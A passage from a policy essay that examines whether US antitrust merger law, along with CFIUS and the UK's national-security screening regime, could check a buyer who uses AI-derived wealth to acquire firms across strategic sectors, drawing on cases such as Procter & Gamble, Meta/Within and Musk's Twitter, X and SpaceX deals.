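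The government has a mixed record with this theory. It failed to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, and the FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the game maker Activision in 2023, partly because the judge thought Microsoft would gain little by keeping its games from competing consoles. But in December 2023, a federal appeals court accepted most of the FTC's reasoning on Illumina's purchase of GRAIL. Illumina was the only practical supplier of the sequencing machines that GRAIL's competitors needed to develop their cancer tests. The court sent the case back to the FTC because of how it had weighed Illumina's promise to keep supplying those competitors, and Illumina gave up GRAIL.

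A lab that sells a leading model to a whole industry and then buys one company in it would fit the theory well. The lab might also have access to designs that the company's competitors entered into its software. The agencies might accept promises of equal treatment instead of blocking the deal. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports that Ferguson said in September 2026 that such promises were "sometimes the best approach" when a company buys its supplier or customer, but that they can be hard to enforce and may expire before the danger has passed. That is a serious weakness for AI, because a promise to supply today's model does little for competitors once a better one exists.

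The foreclosure theory fails if the founder has never sold the AI to anyone, because the target's competitors lose nothing they had before the purchase, and antitrust law seldom requires a company to share what it has built. Such a case is therefore harder to bring the more closely an owner guards an AI system, even though a system that nobody else can use is the most likely to put the target far ahead.

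### Removing a company that might have entered

Buying a company can remove competition that doesn't exist yet. If the founder would otherwise have built a transformer factory, customers lose an extra supplier. The purchase can also remove the threat of entry, which can keep prices down if the existing firms believe in it. Courts call the first a loss of actual potential competition and the second a loss of perceived potential competition.

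In *United States v. Marine Bancorporation* (1974), the Supreme Court made it hard to block an acquisition on the ground that it removes a potential competitor. A large Seattle bank wanted to buy a bank across the state in Spokane, where three banks held about 92% of deposits. The government argued that the Seattle bank should have entered Spokane by itself or bought a very small bank there. The Court required the government to show that the buyer had another feasible way to enter the market, and that entering that way would probably have made the market noticeably more competitive. State law severely limited the opening of new branches, so the government lost. The Court also left open whether an acquisition violates Section 7 if it removes a future entrant but doesn't affect how firms already in the market behave now.

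Enforcers largely gave up the potential-competition doctrine in the 1980s. The Sling, an antitrust commentary site, credits its revival to the FTC's challenge to Meta's purchase of Within, which made Supernatural, a fitness app for virtual-reality headsets. The FTC argued that Meta, which made the leading headset, would have built a fitness app if it couldn't buy one. In January 2023 Judge Edward Davila accepted that the doctrine was valid and that the market was concentrated. He refused the injunction because the FTC had not shown a reasonable probability of entry, which he defined as noticeably more than 50%. Meta had the money and the engineers, but it lacked fitness instructors and studios, and the evidence didn't show that it had decided to build its own app.

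An AI lead strengthens this theory more than any other in merger law. If an AI system can design a competitive transformer in weeks, its owner could plausibly enter the transformer market and, by the same reasoning, many others. Bezos's proposed holding company, which is reportedly interested in firms that Prometheus could disrupt, may be an example. An internal plan comparing the cost of disrupting a manufacturer with the cost of buying it would be useful evidence for the FTC.

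But the *Within* decision shows that a buyer's ability to enter a market doesn't prove it would have entered without the acquisition. A transformer maker also needs factories, skilled workers, and utilities willing to trust its products for decades, so the founder could truthfully say that buying was the only practical way in. A judge might also doubt that a lab able to enter hundreds of industries was likely to enter any particular one. The theory would be strongest in sectors where most of the work is design, such as software or chips that other firms manufacture.

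### Deep pockets and entrenchment

In the 1960s the government could block a company from buying its way into a new market simply because it was much stronger than the target's competitors. The leading case is *FTC v. Procter & Gamble* (1967). Procter & Gamble, then the country's largest advertiser, sold soap and detergent but no bleach. In 1957 it bought Clorox, which had nearly half of the market for household liquid bleach. All liquid bleach is chemically the same, so brands depended on advertising, which Procter & Gamble bought at large discounts.

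The Supreme Court held that Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox was illegal, and the company had to give Clorox up. The Court reasoned that small bleach makers would compete less aggressively for fear of retaliation, and that newcomers would be reluctant to challenge such a rich opponent. It also treated Procter & Gamble as the company most likely to enter the bleach market itself. Cheaper advertising was no defence, because the Court held that possible savings can't justify an illegal merger.

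With AI in place of advertising, the decision describes the founder fairly closely. If the founder bought a transformer maker with half the market, smaller manufacturers might well hesitate to build new factories against an owner with a billion dollars and better engineering software. The Court has never overruled the decision.

The entrenchment theory dates from a period when enforcement was at its height, according to PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*. In 1966 the Supreme Court condemned a supermarket merger that left an HHI below 300, and Justice Potter Stewart complained that the only consistent thread in such cases was that "the Government always wins". The DOJ and FTC both abandoned the theory in 1982. In a 2001 paper that Quillian and Nabili quote, the DOJ wrote that efficiency benefits consumers "even if rivals that fail to offer an equally 'good deal' suffer", and that it was illogical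 to prohibit mergers because they help companies produce or innovate more efficiently. Earlier that year the European Commission had blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell partly on a related theory, after the DOJ had agreed to the deal with conditions.

The Supreme Court has moved in the same direction as the DOJ. In *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986), it held that a meatpacker could not challenge a competitor's merger merely because the merged firm would become more efficient and take its business. In 1993 it held that low prices are predatory only if they are below the seller's costs and the seller is likely to recover the losses later.

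The 2023 Guidelines bring back entrenchment as a concern for mergers that may strengthen or extend a dominant position. Whether the founder's purchase did this or only improved the company would depend on details that nobody could know in advance. Suppose a transformer costs competitors $1 million to make, and AI lets the founder make it for $700,000. The founder could sell it for $950,000, which is below every competitor's cost and above its own. Utilities would save money, and the price would be lawful. If the competitors then closed their factories, the founder could raise the price above $1 million until someone built new ones, which might take years.

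A judge asked to block the purchase would have to weigh a probable near-term benefit against a possible harm much later. The government would need evidence that competitors would close, that they could not get comparable AI, and that nobody would replace them. Under current doctrine, the founder's advantage would count mainly as a benefit, and would be evidence of harm only if the government could prove all three.

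### The conglomerate cases of 1969 to 1971

In the late 1960s, a few firms used their highly valued shares to buy companies in many unrelated industries. Richard McLaren, who became head of the Antitrust Division in 1969, sued three of them to try to stop such purchases. LTV, an electronics and aerospace group, was buying the steelmaker Jones & Laughlin. Northwest Industries, which owned a railway, was trying to buy the tyre maker B.F. Goodrich. International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) was buying several companies, including the insurer Hartford Fire, the sprinkler maker Grinnell and the vending company Canteen.

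McLaren relied partly on entrenchment and partly on reciprocity, in which a large company buys from suppliers on the understanding that they will buy from its subsidiaries. The Supreme Court had accepted reciprocity in 1965 as a ground for blocking a merger. The same theory could apply to AI labs, which buy large amounts of electricity. A utility hoping to supply a lab's next data centre might buy its transformers from the founder's company.

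McLaren also argued that the merger wave was concentrating the economy as a whole. The trial judges did not accept this argument. A judge in Chicago refused to block the Goodrich bid in 1969. In the Grinnell case, Judge William Timbers found in 1970 that the government had not proved harm in any market. He acknowledged that the law perhaps ought to limit mergers that increase economic concentration, as a matter of social and economic policy, but he thought only Congress could make that change.

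The Supreme Court never ruled on the question, because the parties settled. LTV kept the steelmaker and agreed to sell an airline and a cable company. In 1971 ITT kept Hartford Fire and agreed to sell Canteen, part of Grinnell and other businesses. The ITT settlement became a scandal when the public learned that an ITT subsidiary had pledged money for the 1972 Republican convention. The public also learned that President Nixon had told the DOJ to drop its Grinnell appeal, though he soon relented. The episode somewhat supports McLaren's concern that companies of this size acquire political influence as well as market share. It also shows the danger of letting politicians decide which conglomerates to challenge.

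The cases against the 1960s conglomerates give a modern agency little legal support for stopping a founder who buys one company in each of fifty industries. The government lost at trial, those rulings don't bind other courts, and settlements set no precedent. The founder's acquisitions would still closely resemble those of the conglomerates, which also paid with shares that investors valued highly.

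### A series of purchases

The 2023 Guidelines allow the agencies to examine a series of acquisitions together instead of judging only the latest one. If a company with 20% of a market buys ten competitors with 2% each, its share doubles to 40%, but each purchase raises the HHI by less than 160, and the early ones by only about 80. The agencies look for a pattern or strategy of acquisitions in the same or related lines of business, so this approach would cover a founder who bought a relay maker and then its competitors.

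The FTC's case over anaesthesia practices in Texas shows another limit. The private-equity firm Welsh Carson created the company that bought the practices, but held only a minority stake by the time the FTC sued. In 2024 a federal judge let the case against the company continue but dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson, because holding a minority stake was not itself a continuing violation. The firm later settled with the FTC. A founder who planned a series of purchases and then reduced their stake might be similarly hard to hold responsible.

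The theory doesn't help with purchases in unrelated markets. If each of fifty purchases raises concentration by zero, the total rise is also zero, and the agencies have no agreed way to measure the purchases' combined effect. They would have to show that the fifty companies affected one another's markets, perhaps because they all relied on the same AI or because customers had to buy from several of them.

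### Should the law stop at competition?

Supporters of the present limit say it is predictable, because two companies can estimate their market shares and calculate the change in the HHI before signing. A test of excessive private power has no comparable measure, and officials could use it against owners they disliked. States and members of Congress are already scrutinising recent DOJ merger decisions over allegations of political interference, according to Mondaq's account of enforcement under Trump. Some critics think the current guidelines go too far even without such a test. Reason's *Meet the New FTC* objects that the guidelines abandon the consumer welfare standard, which judges a merger by its effect on customers, for an outdated reliance on market shares.

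Supporters also point out that customers would benefit if AI makes transformers cheaper. Blocking the purchase because competitors would struggle to keep up would protect those competitors at the customers' expense.

The opposing view is that concentrated private power is a harm in itself. Its advocates cite the Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950, which extended Section 7 to purchases of assets and clarified that it covered more than mergers between direct competitors. In *Brown Shoe*, the Supreme Court found that Congress had acted out of fear of rising economic concentration and had valued local control of industry and the survival of small businesses. Senator Estes Kefauver, a sponsor of the act, warned during the debate that people who lose control of their economic welfare also lose the means to direct their political future. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, argued in 1979 that ignoring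 such political values in antitrust was bad history and bad policy.

The legal scholar Robert Bork and his followers answered that judges must apply the words Congress enacted, and those words concern competition. The House's 1949 report on the Celler-Kefauver bill supports both sides, because it said the bill covered conglomerate mergers, but only if they substantially lessened competition or tended to create a monopoly. That reading seems legally better because it gives effect to the whole statutory sentence. But it doesn't settle whether Congress should have gone further, and Kefauver's warning describes the concern about AI wealth better than a market-share test does.

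Current officials invoke both market power and broader political concerns. In a March 2026 speech, *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2026) objected to concentrated market power that impedes citizens' "political, technological, and economic independence", not to "bigness" as such. He also warned that treating antitrust as a cure for many social ills leads people to expect too much of it. An owner with modest shares of fifty markets could limit that independence without having market power in any of them, so even Ferguson's broader language would not obviously cover the founder.

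### Challenges after closing

The government has no fixed deadline for suing over a purchase that has closed, whether or not it was reported. Du Pont bought its General Motors stake between 1917 and 1919, the DOJ sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court held that the government could act whenever the stake threatened competition. In a case about AI, suing late would help the agencies, because they could show what the buyer had done with the company instead of predicting it.

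Finding a remedy for a completed acquisition can be difficult. When the Supreme Court ordered du Pont to sell its shares in 1961, it called divestiture simple and sure, but shares are easier to separate than a business. In 2007 the FTC found that a merger of hospitals near Chicago had violated Section 7 and raised prices. Because the hospitals had been integrated for seven years, the FTC ordered them to negotiate separately with insurers instead of splitting up. If a founder had rebuilt a factory around a private AI system, a new owner might be unable to run the equipment without the founder's software.

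The FTC let Facebook, now Meta, buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but challenged both deals in 2020. It sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation, so it had to prove that Meta had monopoly power. That is much harder than showing under Section 7 of the Clayton Act that a merger may lessen competition.

Boasberg held that monopoly power had to exist at the time of judgment. The FTC had sued under a provision that lets it go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The agency argued that an injunction could also address continuing harm from a past violation. Boasberg thought such a rule might be sensible but that Congress had not enacted it.

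TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and by 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at their friends' posts. Even with YouTube excluded from the market, Meta's share of users' time was 54% and falling. Courts have usually required a considerably larger share to find monopoly power, and Boasberg noted that the Supreme Court had never found it in a firm with less than 75%. He did not decide whether Meta's purchases had been anticompetitive.

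Boasberg's treatment of Meta's profits would matter for a buyer with better AI. The FTC argued that years of unusually high profits showed monopoly power. He replied that good management, better advertising technology or successful risky investments could equally explain them, and that the FTC's experts had not ruled these out. A founder whose transformer company earned enormous profits could offer the same explanations, and they might well be true.

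The FTC appealed in January 2026. It argues that the court should have judged Meta's power as of the date of the lawsuit (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta answers that Boasberg was right to look at the present. The FTC was still pressing the appeal in October (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*). If the ruling stands, a company can gain from delay in any market that changes quickly, because the power it had when the FTC sued may have faded by the time of trial. The rule has some logic, since breaking up a company that is no longer dominant may do little for customers, but it could also let a company hold a monopoly for several years and keep what it bought.

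The ruling does not directly limit the DOJ, which sues under a different provision, or Section 7 cases that the FTC tries before its own judges. Neither route would be easy against the founder. Suppose the transformer maker had 24% of the market when the founder bought it and reached 80% ten years later because AI made its products better and cheaper. The purchase itself combined no market shares. The Sherman Act does not forbid a monopoly that a company wins by outcompeting its rivals, so the government would need more, such as evidence that the founder had since bought up competitors or cut them off from supplies.

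## Would these checks catch an AI-rich buyer of firms in strategic sectors?

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is a recent example of a very rich outsider buying control of an important communications company. His money came from Tesla and SpaceX, not AI, but he owned no other social network, so the agencies faced a buyer with no share of the target's market.

### Musk and Twitter

Musk bought 9.1% of Twitter's shares between late January and early April 2022, and disclosed the stake on 4 April. Ten days later he offered to buy the whole company at $54.20 a share. Twitter's board resisted at first but agreed later that month to sell for about $44 billion.

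Musk had not notified the agencies of his early purchases of Twitter stock. Because his stake was below 10%, that was lawful if he bought solely for investment, but not if he already meant to influence the company. Sisco and Toonkel, in *Elon Musk's Early Twitter Purchase Under FTC Scrutiny*, reported that the FTC had opened an inquiry into his intent. The FTC's inflation adjustment in January 2022 had raised the maximum penalty to $46,517 a day. A violation lasting from early February to early June could have cost Musk about $5.6 million, on a stake worth about $4 billion at the price he offered. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced a result.

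The 30-day waiting period for Musk's purchase of the whole of Twitter expired in early June without a Second Request, according to Fox Business' *Musk's Twitter acquisition clears U.S. antitrust review*. Competition Policy International had reported little expectation that the agencies would reject the deal, and the businesses did not overlap.

The day after Twitter's board agreed to sell, the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, called on the FTC, the DOJ and the Federal Communications Commission to block the deal. In a letter published by the House Judiciary Committee (2022), Republican members warned Lina Khan, the FTC's chair and a former legal director of the institute, that the group might be trying to use its ties to her to limit free speech online. The letter may have made the FTC more cautious, but the review would probably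 have ended the same way without it, because one man's control of a place where politicians and journalists argue does not violate Section 7 unless competition also suffers.

### X, xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023. His social network X, formerly Twitter, gave xAI a large body of posts to train its models on and an app through which to reach users. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion and xAI at $80 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025). SpaceX, a rocket company that also works for the US military, then bought xAI on 2 February 2026.

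The agencies may never have received notice of either merger. Transfers between companies with the same ultimate parent are exempt from filing, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as "between entities under common control". That is an accounting term, but the HSR rules have their own test of control. Musk easily met it at SpaceX, where he held 85.1% of the votes before the company went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His share of the votes at xAI is less clear. Consilium Law, a legal blog, suggests only that the exemption may have applied to the SpaceX deal. Because filings are confidential, outsiders can't rule out that the companies filed.

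Some of the smaller investors did file. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) lists 80 deals whose waiting periods the agencies ended early in March 2026, and six of them name Musk as the other party. One is Tesla's conversion of its xAI investment into a small stake in SpaceX, which Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes. The other filers were Valor Equity Partners, DFJ Growth, Gigafund and two partnerships called VG 1.0 and VGX 1.0. The rules thus probably required more of investors taking minority stakes in SpaceX than of Musk, who was combining the companies.

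Merging businesses that Musk already controlled removed no independent competitor. But the only advance review of Twitter took place in 2022, before xAI existed. Reviewers could not have asked then what Twitter's posts would be worth to an AI developer, or whether Musk would favour his own lab over others that wanted them.

Musk has since become a buyer with AI-derived capital. Axios reported that SpaceX is contracted to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion. In June 2026 the FTC ended the merger waiting period early for the purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, a start-up whose parts carry data by light inside AI data centres. Three former SpaceX engineers had founded it the year before, according to The Next Web's *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh* (2026). Converge Digest's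 *Elon Musk to Acquire Mesh Optical Technologies* (2026) points out that the notice names Musk himself as the buyer. The rule that traces a purchase to the person who ultimately controls the buyer therefore works when somebody files. The public notice gives no price and no reason for the deal.

The next test may be a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which the companies were negotiating at the end of November. The common-control exemption probably would not cover it. Tesla filed in its own name in March, which suggests that Musk, its chief executive, does not control it under the HSR rules. A former Justice Department official told Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, that the antitrust risks were real, but that regulators generally see mergers along a supply chain as good for competition because they can make the chain more efficient.

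### A trader with $30 billion

Musk is famous, and reporters follow what he buys. A less visible buyer would test the rules harder. Suppose a US citizen has made $30 billion by trading with an AI system that nobody else has ever used, and owns no other business. The trader makes these purchases:

- all of a company that makes equipment for electricity grids, for $2 billion;
- 9% of a listed telecoms supplier worth $20 billion, for $1.8 billion;
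- twelve companies that write control software for water systems, each from a different owner, for $100 million each;
- the engineers of a drone start-up and a non-exclusive licence to its technology, for $800 million;
- a company that packages chips, for $400 million, through a new LLC in which the trader and a friend each hold 49% and an unrelated investor holds 2%.

| Purchase | Notified in advance? | Would a reviewer see the trader and the wider pattern? | Section 7 case? | Risk under the avoidance rule |
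|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid equipment | Yes | The trader, yes; the pattern, only in part | Weak | Very low |
| Telecoms stake | No, if the trader stays passive | Not from a filing, though the stake becomes public | None while the stake is passive | Low, but a penalty is likely if the trader was never passive |
| Water software | No | No | Possibly strong if the companies compete, otherwise none | Low if the twelve sales are separate |
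| Drone engineers and licence | No, on FTC staff's past advice | Only from the news | Weak | High |
| Chip packaging | No | No | Weak | Moderate, or high if the trader has promised to buy out the investor |

The agencies would hear in advance about one purchase out of sixteen, and about $2 billion of the $6.2 billion that the trader spends.

#### The purchase that the agencies see

The grid deal is worth more than $535.5 million, so the trader must file regardless of the size of either party. The trader is the ultimate parent, and the filing has to name the companies the trader already controls. It should include the water-software companies if the trader bought them first. However, the older form lets filers omit subsidiaries with less than $10 million in assets, which may exclude a small software company. If the trader buys them a month after filing, the trader does not have to update the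 filing. The chip packager would not be listed as a controlled company in either case, because under the rules the trader does not control the LLC.

Congress has removed one obstacle to a Section 7 case. The original 1914 text, which Applied Antitrust's *Introduction to Mergers* sets beside the current one, covered only corporations that bought shares in other corporations, and its test chiefly concerned competition between the two. The present text covers any "person" and any line of commerce, so it reaches a private individual with no competing business. The facts still don't help the government, because the purchase adds no market share and cuts off no competitor's supplies. A potential-competition case would need evidence that the trader would otherwise have built a grid-equipment business, and a person who has only ever traded securities can plausibly deny that.

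One deal on the March list suggests how the agencies would respond. SoftBank, the Japanese investor that pledged $30 billion to OpenAI in 2026, was buying DigitalBridge, an American firm that manages investments in data centres, mobile-phone towers and fibre networks. The agencies ended the waiting period early. They may well have been right, since a large stake in AI does not by itself make a buyer a danger to competition, but antitrust review did not hold up a major AI investor's purchase of communications infrastructure for even the standard month.

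#### The purchases they don't see

Whether these checks would catch the telecoms stake depends largely on how the trader behaves. Securities law requires anyone holding more than 5% of a listed company to disclose the stake, so analysts and journalists would know about the trader's 9%. Asking for a board seat, or pressing the supplier to run its network equipment on the trader's AI, would invite the question the FTC asked about Musk. If the evidence showed that the trader had intended this all along, the trader could owe penalties for every day since the stake passed $133.9 million. But a penalty for late notice wouldn't establish that the stake harms competition, and the trader could file, wait 30 days and probably keep the shares.

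The water-software purchases are the most likely to violate Section 7. Suppose twenty companies sell this software and each has 5% of the market. The HHI is then 20 × 5², or 500. The trader's first purchase doesn't change the index, because the trader had no share before. The second raises it by 2 × 5 × 5, or 50, and the third by 100. The seventh takes the trader to 35% of the market and raises the index by 300, which is enough for the agencies to presume harm under the 2023 guidelines. After the twelfth, the trader has 60% of the market and the index is 3,800.

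None of the twelve sales requires notice. Complaints would most likely come from the customers, which are water utilities. Many are public bodies that ask several suppliers to bid. If the trader kept the twelve company names, a utility might not realise that three of its four bidders had the same owner. Once the agencies knew, they could sue at any time, and their case would resemble the one against the company that bought up anaesthesia practices in Texas. If the twelve products instead do different jobs, such as opening dam gates, detecting leaks and billing households, the purchases do not raise concentration and the government has very little basis for a challenge.

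The drone deal carries the most risk of a dispute over notification, because a senior FTC staffer has contradicted the old staff advice on such deals and the DOJ is investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq. If a court held that the trader had in effect bought assets for $800 million, the deal would have been reportable whatever the size of the start-up. A year-long violation could cost the trader 2.4% of the price. The government might win that case and still have no Section 7 case, because the trader makes no drones, whereas Nvidia was hiring the designers of a competing chip.

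For the chip packager, as for the founder's LLC, the outcome depends on the terms of the 2% investor's stake. The structure also affects later filings. If the LLC later made a purchase large enough to report, it would file as its own ultimate parent. The filing would name the trader as a 49% holder but would not have to list the grid company among the businesses under the LLC's control.

### The same purchases by Microsoft or Google

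If Microsoft made the sixteen purchases, the column on notification would hardly change. Microsoft would have to report the grid deal, but like the trader, it could buy the twelve software companies and hire the drone engineers without notifying the agencies. The notification threshold doesn't depend on how well the agencies know the buyer.

The telecoms stake could be treated differently. If Microsoft or Google sells phone companies anything that competes with the supplier's products, FTC staff would presume that the investment was not passive, and the company would have to file or show that it was passive. The trader has no products and so faces no such presumption.

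The larger differences are in the case the agencies could build against each buyer. Microsoft and Google rent out cloud computing and sell AI models and software to businesses, including utilities. After buying a water-software company, either might charge that company's competitors more for cloud services or use what it learned from hosting them. Either might also be a plausible entrant into control software and have internal documents discussing the idea. If the trader bought the company, its competitors would not depend on the trader for such services, and the trader may have no such documents.

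The agencies, senators and competitors are also watching the incumbents. In the trader's case, the owner of a rival dam-software company would first have to find out that the trader existed.

This attention has not yet led to a public case over an acqui-hire, so an incumbent making these purchases might well keep all of them too. But it would be more likely to receive questions and a Second Request, and the government would have more legal theories to use against it.

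### What the table leaves out

The table lists each kind of purchase separately, and the law also has no category for all of them combined. After the sixteenth deal, one person controls a supplier to electricity grids and a set of companies whose software runs water systems, and also has a drone programme, an interest in chip packaging and a tenth of a telecoms supplier. Even if every deal had required notice, reviewers would have examined each market separately and found most no more concentrated than before.

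A deal can become known even if it doesn't require merger notification. The trade press would report the drone engineers' departure, and the start-up's military customers would ask who now employed them. Some purchases in these sectors also need approval from a specialist regulator. For example, the Federal Communications Commission approves transfers of communications licences, and federal and state energy regulators review many sales of utilities. The trader avoids most of these reviews by buying companies that supply utilities and phone networks, rather than the utilities and networks themselves. Foreign-investment review would not apply either, because the trader is American.

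Foreign merger authorities might catch deals the US agencies miss, but they often have the same difficulty. The EU's main test requires at least two of the companies involved to have large sales in Europe. A private trader with no business there may not count as one of the two, and so might be able to buy a grid company with a billion euros of European sales without a filing in Brussels. Some individual countries' own thresholds would probably apply.

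The "weak" and "none" entries in the table may also be the right answers. The grid company may make better equipment under its new owner and charge its customers less. A supporter of the present law would add that the trader can lose the $30 billion by running sixteen businesses badly. On that view, the only failure in the table is the water software, where the law would forbid the result if the agencies knew of it. A lower threshold or better monitoring would be the remedy. But a government might reasonably want to know who controls its water software even when there are plenty of competitors, and merger review will not provide that information.

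### The people doing the reviewing

Much of what the table describes depends on judgment, such as whether to investigate an unreported deal or try an old legal theory on a new kind of buyer. The people who make these judgments have less job security than they used to, and some have less experience than their predecessors.

The FTC should have five commissioners but has two, both Republicans. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The law at the time allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this limit on removal was unconstitutional. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC and similar bodies,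 as CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* explains. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts concluded that under the Constitution "the President may remove his subordinates at will."

Supporters of the ruling say that officials who exercise executive power should answer to someone voters can remove. The drawback for merger review is that a president can now dismiss a commissioner who votes to sue a friend's company or refuses to sue an enemy's. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, the ruling left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the DOJ is. The article also reports that Andrew Ferguson defended the FTC's continuing role alongside the DOJ.

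The DOJ was never independent in that way. Gail Slater, who led its Antitrust Division after a bipartisan Senate confirmation, left in February 2026 amid reports that she had clashed with the White House over mergers, according to the National Law Review. Adam Candeub, a former general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, now leads the division, but the Senate has not yet confirmed him.

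Experienced staff have also been leaving, and those who remain are more hesitant, according to the headline findings of Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*. A recent chief of the Antitrust Division said that applicants no longer needed the substantial record it used to ask for, which he presented as good news for young lawyers. That may be true, and a capable young lawyer can calculate the HHI, but bringing the first conglomerate case in half a century would take people who have tried difficult merger cases and whose superiors will support them if they lose.

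These changes matter less than they seem to for the trader's grid deal, because even an independent and fully staffed agency would have had no good case to bring. They matter more where the law leaves room for discretion, as with the drone deal, the LLC and a merger of SpaceX and Tesla. A buyer with $30 billion can hire former officials and give money to campaigns, and a White House may be tempted to intervene for or against the buyer. In 1971 President Nixon told the DOJ to drop an appeal against ITT, and a different president might order an investigation of a buyer he disliked.

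Congress and the states provide some check on the federal agencies. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They can't order the agencies to challenge a merger, but they can hold hearings and demand documents about why the agencies let one through. Democrats also won 22 of the 34 state attorney-general offices that were decided in November or still being finalised. Attorneys general can sue over deals that the federal agencies have cleared, but they too would need a Section 7 case, and they have the same trouble finding out about unreported deals.

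The timetable is also a problem, because it suits a few large purchases better than many quick ones. If the trader signed all sixteen agreements on 1 March, the agencies would receive one filing and have about a month to decide whether to look further. The other fifteen deals could close that same week. A Second Request might then delay the grid purchase for most of a year, while the trader already owned the water companies and employed the drone engineers. An AI system that could examine a hundred targets at once would speed up the trader's work, while the agencies would still have the statutory 30 days. If the trader did have to file for several deals, the waiting periods would run at the same time, and the FTC and the DOJ might divide the deals according to which agency knew the industry better.

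### What would slow the buyer down

The trader's main obstacles are commercial. Owners have to be willing to sell, and buying control usually costs more than the market price. In the SpaceX talks, Tesla's shareholders would probably want a premium of around 20% or more (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance*). On a company worth about $1.6 trillion, that is about $320 billion. At the same premium, the trader's $30 billion would buy companies with a market value of $25 billion, which is not enough for a single large utility group, let alone an industry. The trader could buy more by borrowing, as Musk did when he financed Twitter partly with about $13 billion of bank loans.

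The premium would probably rise with each purchase. Once the trader had bought five water-software companies, the owners of the others could guess that theirs were worth more than $100 million to this buyer. If they knew about the AI system, they could ask for a share of the expected gains. A price above $133.9 million would also require a filing if the parties were large enough, so rising prices might eventually bring the purchases to regulators' attention.

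Sellers can also refuse. In February 2025 Musk and other investors offered $97 billion for OpenAI's assets, and its board turned them down. Listed companies have formal defences against unwanted buyers. In April 2022, the day after Musk's offer for Twitter became public, Twitter's board adopted a poison pill. If anyone bought 15% of the company without the board's approval, the other shareholders could buy new shares at a discount and dilute the stake. A telecoms supplier could do the same to stop the trader's 9% stake from growing.

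A buyer who already runs the target faces additional checks. Two committees of independent directors are negotiating the SpaceX–Tesla merger, and Musk can't take part because he runs both companies. Holders of more than half of all Tesla shares would have to vote for the deal, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. The European Commission and the Chinese authorities would probably have to approve it too, and SpaceX's work for the US military may worry Beijing. The Wall Street Journal's sources warned that the talks could still drag on.

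These defences protect shareholders, who want a good price. Twitter's board gave up its poison pill within two weeks, once Musk had shown that he could pay. If a grid equipment maker receives a generous cash offer, its board has little reason to ask whether one person should own that company along with a dozen others, and shareholders could sue if it refused the offer on those grounds.

Publicity similarly puts pressure on buyers of famous companies, as the letters to the FTC about Twitter show, and it would make a large defence contractor difficult to buy. It has little effect on purchases of private companies that few people have heard of. The water-software companies have no listed shares, so they have no public disclosure of stakes and no poison pill. A founder who owns most of such a company and wants to retire can sell it for $100 million after a few weeks of talks.

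## What would it take to review the buyer as well as the market?

Officials reviewing a merger ask what the purchase would do to a market, not whether one person, such as the trader with $30 billion, ought to own a grid-equipment maker, a chip packager and a dozen sellers of water software. Governments do ask that kind of question about some buyers, usually for national security reasons.

### The American screen for foreign buyers

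The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also covered some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The committee considers who the buyer is, including any ties to a foreign government, and what the buyer could do with the business. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or order a foreign owner to sell. Courts can check whether the government followed a fair procedure but can't review the president's decision itself.

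Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel shows how much discretion a president has. President Biden blocked it in January 2025 on national-security grounds. In June President Trump allowed the same two companies to combine, after they signed an agreement with the government and gave it a "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

CFIUS has no power over the trader, who is American and uses no foreign money. It might have some over an American founder who raised money from a foreign sovereign fund, if the fund gained enough say over a sensitive company. The usual reason for examining only foreign investors is that a foreign government might direct its own companies, whereas American owners answer to American courts and regulators. That is a good answer to fears of espionage or sabotage, but not to the concern that one owner, of any nationality,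 might own too much.

### The British screen for every buyer

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. Whatever the price, a buyer must get approval before its stake passes 25%, 50% or 75% in a company that does specified work in one of 17 sensitive sectors. These include AI, communications, computing hardware, defence and energy. A purchase completed without approval is void, and the buyer can be fined up to 5% of worldwide turnover.

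The government can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, if they give someone material influence over a company or control of certain assets. The Act's definition of an asset includes "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, so the American dispute over whether know-how counts doesn't arise in Britain. In 2022 the government blocked the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor know-how to a Chinese company. It has also issued orders about small stakes, including 12.93% of Paragraf, an electronics company, and 24.5% of the telecoms group BT (UK government, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, 2022).

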